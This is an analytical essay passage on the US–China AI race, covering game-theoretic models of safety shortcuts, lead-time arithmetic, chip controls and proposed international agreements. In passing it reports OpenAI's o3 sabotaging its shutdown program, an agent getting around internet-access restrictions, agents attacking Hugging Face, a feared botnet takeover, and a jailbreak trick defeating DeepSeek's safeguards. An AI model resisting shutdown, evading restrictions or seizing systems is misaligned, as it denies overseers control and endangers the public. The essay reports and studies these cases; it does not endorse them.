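Many people who reject Dodge and Hochberg's conclusion still think democracies must keep their lead. Anthropic's *2028* paper describes one future in which American models are 12–24 months ahead of Chinese ones and another in which Chinese companies are close behind or level. The company prefers the first partly because authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that need. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate, and that a large lead would give the United States leverage in talks with China.

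Amodei made a stronger claim about military power in his June essay, writing that a country three years behind in AI might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

Three years is several times longer than any current measurement of the gap. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities count as a lead, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks people have asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than they have demonstrated it.

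Companies also have an interest in describing AI as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the theme to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Anthropic's proposals would hold back companies that compete with it for customers, which is a reason to check its evidence but not proof that the evidence is wrong.

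Some of that evidence concerns safety at Chinese companies. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the worry about misuse, but they don't show whether a Chinese company would be more careless than an American one about losing control of its own systems. The best-documented failures of that kind in 2026 were American.

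### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the idea that a close race is dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

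A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team would have to lower its own below s − Δ, so it could expect at most s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

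s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If Δ = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity, e, to 0.5 raises the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues also give the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities that two teams might have:

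| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher μ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less, so the risk falls. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first row would rise to 67%.

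Knowing a rival's capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When each team knows both capabilities, two strong teams may discover that they are almost level, and both then cut corners. The last row is an exception. With less enmity and less difference in skill, the risk is lower when each team knows both capabilities.

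Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the result depends on how much luck there is. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins. They add a number m, called decisiveness, and make state 1's chance of winning

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A state that is ahead by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when m = 1 and an 88% chance when m = 10. In their main numerical example, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only when m is above about 6. Below that, it makes the race safer, because states that are far behind see that cutting corners would gain them little.

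Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race to show how secrecy can do harm. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. The researchers think credible information about the Soviet missiles might have prevented the build-up, although they chose this case to illustrate their model, not to test it.

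AI in 2026 looks close to the dangerous case. Companies can test their rivals' released models, so they know a good deal about one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and when states think progress will be quick, and both seem true of frontier models. This is another reason for monitors to report only whether a state complied, since a close rival that knew the exact size of the state's training runs might learn how little it would need to do to get ahead.

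But neither model includes an agreement, and the teams can choose only how many precautions to take. Knowing that a rival is keeping a promise is also different from knowing how capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as one way out of the race, but warn that secrecy can interfere with the trust they need.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a democracy racing an autocracy takes fewer precautions than one racing another democracy. This follows from their assumption that democracies care more about avoiding disasters, which they support mainly with research on casualties in war. But an autocracy's ruling party might be as cautious as a democracy if it feared losing control of its own AI.

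In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, which seems realistic for AI. A state's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses 55% of the safety level it would have chosen if only the winner's tests were dangerous, unless that level was already the maximum.

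The models give mixed support to Anthropic's wish for a longer lead. In the version where both teams' capabilities are known, a large gap is safe because the second team gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that if the rivalry is moderate or the trailing state is not very capable, that state will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier study by Stafford and others found that a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. A longer American lead might therefore make China more reckless if the two countries became hostile enough.

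### How much time a lead buys

A lead is the time a follower would need, at its present speed, to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose that both countries have been moving at the same speed, and the leader slows to a fraction f of it while the follower does not slow. The lead then shrinks by 1 − f months every month, so a lead of L months lasts

L/(1 − f) months.

| Leader's speed | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
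|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Three quarters | 16 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Nine tenths | 40 months | 60 months | 90 months |

A smaller slowdown makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay. A leader that is six months ahead can run at half speed for twelve months before the follower catches up. It does six months' worth of development in that time, so safety researchers gain six months. They gain the same amount if the leader runs at three-quarter speed for 24 months. At any reduced speed, a leader that is L months ahead can delay its progress by L months before the follower catches up. Amodei gives the same limit for pacing by democracies alone in his September essay, in a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

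That limit is a problem for his plan. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If China kept going at full speed, a six-month lead would not allow even a one-year delay, and a government that kept three months in reserve could delay for only three. The 12–24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be enough.

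No one seems to have decided how much of a lead would make slowing down acceptable. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the lead would need to be, and none had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse for not regulating. That would happen if the required lead grew whenever the actual lead did.

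### How far behind China is

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Mozilla had estimated a gap of three to six months in September and that Epoch AI put one recent pair of models six to seven months apart. It also reported that new restrictions might widen the gap to nine months.

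CAISI placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed the gap holding roughly steady, and that CAISI, as a US government agency, may have a political agenda.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict all of these, but the gap it reports is in scores, not time. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, the Index said the gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. If the leader's score were rising by half a per cent a month, that lead would amount to more than five months.

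The lag of open-weight models only roughly indicates one country's lead over another. Companies on both sides have unreleased models, and Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models private. A secret military project would not appear in the comparison. Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. CAISI's private tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro close to GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own report had compared it with newer American models. Testing a model also does not measure how many copies of it a country can run, which depends on how many chips the country has.

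### Whether China would keep its speed

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the follower's speed depends on the leader, which the formula for a lead does not account for. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. They can also adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, and they benefit from published research and sometimes from espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that China is about 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely.

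If the leader slows to a fraction f of its former speed and the follower slows to a larger fraction g, a lead of L months lasts L/(g − f) months. For example, if the United States drops to half speed and China, with less to copy, drops to three quarters, a six-month lead lasts 24 months. It would last 12 if China kept its full speed. The United States can therefore delay its progress by 12 months instead of 6. If both slow equally, the lead never runs out. Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. If China depends on American models that much, it will gain less from an American slowdown than Dodge and Hochberg suppose.

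The effect on the American lead also depends on how companies slow down. According to ChinaTalk, limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies instead kept developing models but tested each one for six more months before release, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might not shrink. However, delaying releases does not slow the growth of capabilities, so it would do little about dangers that arise inside the laboratory.

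Computing power could also protect the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute loses less ground than expected. If the United States gave up half its compute, it would still have 4.5 times as much as China and would have lost a little under a third of its advantage, measured in doublings. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly compares a tenfold advantage with safety rules that it expects to cost only 1–2%, though that estimate does not cover a pause.

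Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If five American companies split the ninefold advantage equally and China put all its chips into one project, each company would have only 1.8 times as much compute as that project. In this respect, competition among American companies weakens the country's position against China.

China has other advantages, but Qian doubts they would help it much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks enough advanced chips to turn the extra power into computing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

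These replies suggest that the United States could moderately slow AI development, at least for a year or so, without losing its lead. They offer less support for a long slowdown, because a follower with nothing left to copy would have more reason to develop its own methods, and a single theft of model weights could erase months of the lead.

### What companies did in 2026

Competition led Anthropic to weaken a well-known safety promise in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

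Six months later, two leading companies paused some of their work without waiting for an agreement. In August OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

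Rivalry evidently does not rule out restraint. But these pauses followed alarming incidents, covered only part of the companies' work, and left each company free to decide when to resume. They also took little from the lead over China, since even a complete two-week stop would shorten it by only half a month. They are therefore poor evidence that a company would hold back for a year while a rival was catching up.

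Anthropic's revised policy refers to competitors in general, and the company's closest competitors are American. A rule that applied to every company in the United States would remove much of the competitive pressure without any agreement from China.

### Two different games

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". If the US and a rival government both believe this, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. For illustration, suppose each government scores 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. A government that races scores 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and score 1, although both would have scored 3 if they had held back.

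Inspections can change this result if a violation has consequences. Suppose a government caught racing receives a payoff of 1 instead of 4. Racing then has a lower expected payoff than holding back once the chance of detection exceeds one third, which is the compliance condition of the inspection game with G = 1 and L = 2.

The game changes if the racers might lose control of what they build. Suppose that any race, even by one side alone, has a probability d of ending in a disaster that leaves everyone with 0. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − d), which is less than 3 if d is above 25%. In that case, each government would rather hold back if the other does too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which a government races only because it fears that the other will.

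How sure a government must be depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. If it believes that the other side will hold back with probability q, holding back is the better choice when

3q ≥ 4(1 − d)q + (1 − d)(1 − q), or q ≥ (1 − d)/(3d).

The government must be at least 78% sure of the other's restraint if d = 30%, but only 33% sure if d = 50%. Evidence that AI is hard to control can therefore make an agreement easier to reach. Verification also helps in this game, even without penalties, because it makes each side more confident of the other's restraint.

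Dodge and Hochberg supply some of this evidence themselves. In a 2025 experiment they cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that models are beginning to act in ways that protect themselves, and that controlling the spread of such capabilities is "incredibly important". Yet they also want the United States to go as fast as possible, which makes sense only if falling behind China is worse than the added danger of moving quickly.

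China's rulers have reason to fear AI that they can't control, since their power depends on controlling information and armed force. Anthropic says that a growing number of researchers in China's laboratories and policy community worry about AI safety, but that the laboratories' practices lag behind those of American laboratories. Nobody outside China's leadership knows how dangerous its members think the race is. If Beijing put the danger at 50% and Washington put it at 10%, China would be in an assurance game while the United States would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement would depend on penalties that mattered to Washington.

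Pursuing a lead can make cooperation in an assurance game harder. In a security dilemma, whatever one state does to feel safer makes its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but Bauschard asks how China would react. China might reasonably conclude that the advantage was meant for use against it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state may attack a rival to prevent a technology from shifting the balance of power.

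The essay *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* lists powers that Amodei thinks AI could confer, including swarms of armed drones and total surveillance. It describes his fear of China as part of his reason for helping the United States. A Chinese engineer who read the same list would have the same reason to help Beijing.

*The IAEA Solution* describes one way to make restraint attractive to a state that is behind. That state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper treats this pact as self-enforcing, meaning that both sides keep it because they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. When the rewards for being first are high, whether the pact can work depends on how far ahead the leader is.

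### Chip controls as leverage

Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer or withhold. An analysis cited by Anthropic forecasts that Huawei's chips will provide only 4% as much total computing performance as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China's chip shortage seems to be having an effect. Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese company Zhipu delayed its releases after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese customers.

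Using chip controls to win an agreement is a different policy from using them to stay ahead. If Beijing expects the controls to remain whatever it does, it gains nothing by accepting limits. To get China to accept them, Washington would have to be willing to relax some controls, which would shorten its lead. It could give up less of that lead by supplying chips only to data centres that admitted inspectors. Dodge and Hochberg would reject such a trade because they do not want to seek China's cooperation.

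China can also apply pressure. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Washington has to consider Chinese restrictions on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Beijing has also avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump was willing to sell, to develop its own industry. It may therefore value an offer of chips less than its chip shortage suggests.

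This leverage will not last indefinitely. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key parts of the chip supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years, and they expect ten only if enforcement improves. If the half-life is five years, the West would lose half of that control by about 2031. A government that waits for a bigger lead before negotiating may therefore have less to offer in return for an agreement.

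## Proposed agreements and the US–China talks

Nearly every plan for an international agreement on AI uses chips as a reward or a punishment. The plans differ over who should join first, what the members would limit, how they would check on one another, and what they would do about a government that cheated or stayed out. They also differ widely in how much openness they need from China. The US and Chinese governments have promised only to keep talking and to warn each other about serious incidents, which is much less than any of these plans proposes.

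### Democracies first

In June 2026, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries, to make membership increasingly attractive. Members would also defend one another against hostile uses of AI. Governments that already share democratic values would join first. Others could follow once they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

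The safety rules Amodei wants members to coordinate would restrict the release of models more than their development. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could hasten the other three. A government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company could keep training more capable models as fast as it liked, as long as each one passed before release. Amodei bases this approach on how governments certify aircraft. He accepts that governments may need harsher measures if AI comes to look less like an aeroplane and more like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon.

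Coalition members could check one another fairly easily, since their newspapers and courts would make violations hard to hide. China would have made no promises to check. The coalition would affect Chinese AI mainly by withholding chips, and Amodei credits existing export controls with much of America's lead. China could join by giving up AI-powered repression, but a ruling party that considers surveillance essential to its survival is unlikely to do that in exchange for chips. If China refused, the coalition would try to contain and outcompete it.

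Jordan Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, objects that the dangers would cross the coalition's borders. A pathogen designed with AI would threaten members and outsiders alike. He argues that verification needs access to the places where the risks are, and the governments of those places may not trust each other. He also doubts that countries would willingly follow rules they had no part in writing. Developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak hospitals and cyber defences and would suffer badly in an AI-assisted attack. Ryan proposes starting with a United Nations process on verification and eventually giving a body broader than any one coalition the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

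Ryan is right that a group of countries without China cannot inspect Chinese data centres, but including every country does not guarantee inspections either. Nearly every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors. Ryan notes that the United States abandoned a decade of work on a verification protocol for it in 2001.

Amodei's preferred precedent, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly supports his case. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, and China and France did not join until 1992, so a useful treaty can start without every major power and add others later. However, the United States and the Soviet Union were both in it from the beginning, whereas Amodei's coalition would start without America's main rival in AI.

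### Pacing in three steps

By September Amodei wanted to slow development itself, for two reasons he gave in his essay on pacing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly able to help build its next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which persuaded him that in 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

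Amodei's plan starts with the outside evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to admit. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei adds that governments and companies need not take these steps strictly in order, and that some may be much harder than others.

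This is a real change from June, when the coalition offered China a place only if it accepted the members' political standards. The pacing plan envisages an agreement with authoritarian governments as they are. A government could pursue both at once, restricting access to chips to protect its lead while it negotiated. But the governments asking Beijing to slow down would then also be trying to deprive its laboratories of computing power.

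Democracies can pace their own AI development without openness from China, but only for as long as they keep their lead. A global agreement would require either openness or a great deal of inspection. Under Amodei's three-step outline, governments would make reluctant companies accept evaluators, but the outline includes no penalty for a government that breaks its commitments to other governments. Nobody can work out how good the monitoring has to be until the parties agree on that penalty.

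### Washington and Beijing first

In a draft agreement from November 2025, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form an Executive Council to govern the agreement, and that a technical body coordinate the restrictions and checks. Other powerful states might join the council later, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly.

They start with the United States and China because they think no other countries could make a halt last. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped and others did not, a company elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore have to bring in everybody else. To do this, they could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and pressure holdouts with sanctions, visa bans and export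 controls. If a country kept pursuing superintelligence anyway, the coalition would disrupt its project.

The draft would require far more than any other proposal. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, ban some research, and have governments locate existing AI chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities and track every new one. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would sacrifice America's technological lead and useful AI, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand would have little reason to agree to their terms.

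The draft does not require China to become a democracy, but parts of it would work badly in a closed state. Intelligence agencies and domestic police would search for existing chips, using sales records, electricity data, surprise inspections and informants. In China, the police would be searching for chips that their own government might have hidden. Scher and colleagues address this by protecting each power's right to check the other independently. Those checks would help less with the research ban, which depends heavily on whether Chinese scientists could safely talk to an inspector.

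Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, and want a text ready in case a crisis changes leaders' minds. They also expect verification to become harder as chips spread and more countries learn to make them, which is a reason to prepare early. Even with a text ready, a government that signed in a hurry after a disaster would need time to find the chips.

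### Agreement under threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to slow China's AI development to get a deal that binds both sides. Chip restrictions are the obvious way to slow it.

A small calculation shows when a threat of this kind could work. Let R be what China expects from racing under present conditions, D what it expects from the deal, and T the damage that tighter restrictions would do. Without a threat, China signs only if D is greater than R. If Washington will impose the restrictions unless China signs, the condition becomes

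D > R − T.

Suppose racing is worth 5 to China (R), the deal is worth 4 (D), and the threatened chip restrictions would subtract 2 (T). Without the threat, China would refuse the deal because racing is worth more. With the threat, it would accept because racing would be worth only 3. The threat fails if China expects the restrictions even if it signs, since signing would then be worth 2 and racing 3. It also fails if Chinese factories can replace most of the missing chips. If that lowers T to 0.5, racing is worth 4.5 and China refuses.

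The terms of the deal matter as much as the threat. If a deal froze China in second place and was therefore worth only 2 to China, the restrictions would have to do more than 3 units of damage to make it sign. A milder threat would be enough if the deal left China some way to catch up. These numbers are invented, but this difference may be why Goldstein and Salib care about second place.

Recent American policy has aimed more at slowing China's AI development than at bargaining over it. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke afterwards of having the "proper chip restrictions" in place, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not offer to lift them in return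 for limits on AI. China threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end later that month, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. Beijing will not believe an American threat until Washington has held to it despite that kind of response.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a much more dangerous kind of threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if one state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and that fear of sabotage should deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured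 destruction. Rivals might corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position without having signed anything. They suggest making it more stable by spelling out in advance how each side would escalate, and by building large data centres far from cities.

Deterrence of this kind relies on spies, so it doesn't need a free press in China. It does make secrecy dangerous. Suppose that a rival's success would cost a state 100, that sabotage works half the time, and that retaliation would cost 10. If p is the probability that a suspicious project really is a bid for dominance, sabotage pays when

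0.5 × 100 × p > 10, or p > 0.2.

In the earlier example, silence reduced suspicion to 8% for the open state but only to 26% for the closed state. If the threshold for sabotage were 20%, only the closed state's data centres would be at risk. The closed state might therefore admit inspectors to protect them, or it might put them underground, which would raise suspicion further.

The same calculation shows the flaw in the idea, because four out of five attacks at the threshold would hit a project that was not a bid for dominance. Rivals who rely on sabotage would have to guess one another's intentions, possibly within the month that a large training run takes, whereas states that agree on a compute cap at least know the limit. The threat of sabotage also does not protect against a laboratory that loses control of its AI without alarming anyone abroad. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote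 about that danger in November 2026, and according to VOA he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than people.

| Proposal | Who starts | What it limits | How others check | Violators and outsiders | Openness needed in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, coalition | Democracies | Release of dangerous models | Independent testing | Outsiders get no chips | None while China is outside |
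| Amodei, pacing | Companies, then democracies | Rate of progress | Evaluators inside companies | Governments compel companies, with no stated penalty for states | Little until China takes part |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Training compute and some research | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence, informants | Sanctions, then disruption | Some for chips, much more for research |
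| Goldstein and Salib | United States and China | Pace of development in both | Depends on the deal | Throttling if China refuses | Depends on the deal |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Any state able to sabotage | Bids for dominance | Espionage | Sabotage | Little, but secrecy invites attack |

### What Beijing has proposed

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, well before Amodei's essays. The initiative opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, and Beijing would probably see a coalition of democracies as such a group. The initiative also called for testing AI according to its level of risk and keeping it under human control.

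The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai. It gives the United Nations the central role and covers safety as well as data, infrastructure, open-source software and help for developing countries. Its safety measures include assessing risks, developing common ways to test systems and sharing information about threats. It does not cap compute or give foreign inspectors the right to enter laboratories. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters.

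These proposals address Ryan's complaint about legitimacy better than Amodei's coalition does, because developing countries would help write the rules. They do less for verification, because a treaty inspector needs a limit to check and the Action Plan sets none on frontier models. The plan also serves Beijing's interests, since China is behind and short of chips and would gain from open technology and unrestricted trade.

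Xi sounded more cooperative in Shenzhen than China's foreign ministry had when it dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering. He told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But his words about human control are almost unchanged from the 2023 initiative, so they are weak evidence of a new willingness to accept limits. It is still unclear whether Beijing objects to any limit on development or only to one that would leave China behind. An American offer that let China catch up in some respects would help clarify this, but Washington has not publicly made one.

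### What Washington will accept

President Trump has refused to slow AI down. He vowed in late September never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports, and has called AI "almost completely good" while saying it needs careful watching. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

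Trump's administration has preferred voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it.

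The accord could still be of some use to a later agreement if its auditors kept reliable records of how each company used its chips, since treaty inspectors could start from those records instead of building their own. But for now, the Chinese government has little reason to rely on an auditor that an American company can dismiss, nor does the US government have much reason to rely on the voluntary safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in 2024.

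Trump refuses to slow down but is open to some rules. After meeting Xi in November, he said that safeguards would be good, at least on a minimal basis. When reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech site iDNES.cz. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations.

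Some members of Congress want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump's party had just suffered losses in the midterm elections, so a Chinese negotiator might wonder whether American policy will soon become stricter, although Trump could veto a stricter law.

### The agreement of September 2026

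American and Chinese economic officials, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September to prepare for a summit that week. They discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The Chinese side called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, and said they were part of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

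Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that Trump and Xi then met in Washington and signed no formal agreement on AI. Their governments did promise a continuing dialogue and a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Berkowitz reported that the White House announced the dialogue would meet by November.

The two governments published separate accounts of the talks and gave them different names. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The difference in names is harmless, but relying on separate accounts would cause trouble in an arms agreement, because without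 a shared text each government could later claim that it had promised something slightly different.

Economic officials run these talks, so Bessent and He can link AI to chips and tariffs, which gives them something to bargain with. But a trade dispute can also spoil the dialogue. Analysts in the broadcaster CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip rules and an unfinished tariff deal would test relations after Shenzhen.

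The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the United States to raise pacing at the September talks. It argued that a deal would need mutual self-interest rather than trust, and that important groups might ignore pacing until one of the governments treated it as at least possible. Neither government's announcement mentioned pacing.

### What followed in November

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said that it should protect both countries from AI risks, prevent misunderstandings between them, and let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

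A week later, neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set their next meeting for 27 November and were working out its agenda and participants. It is unclear whether they met that day or what they agreed, so the exchange of testing methods remains an intention.

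Trump and Xi reached the unwritten understanding about military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's version of it contains two different rules: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not said which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

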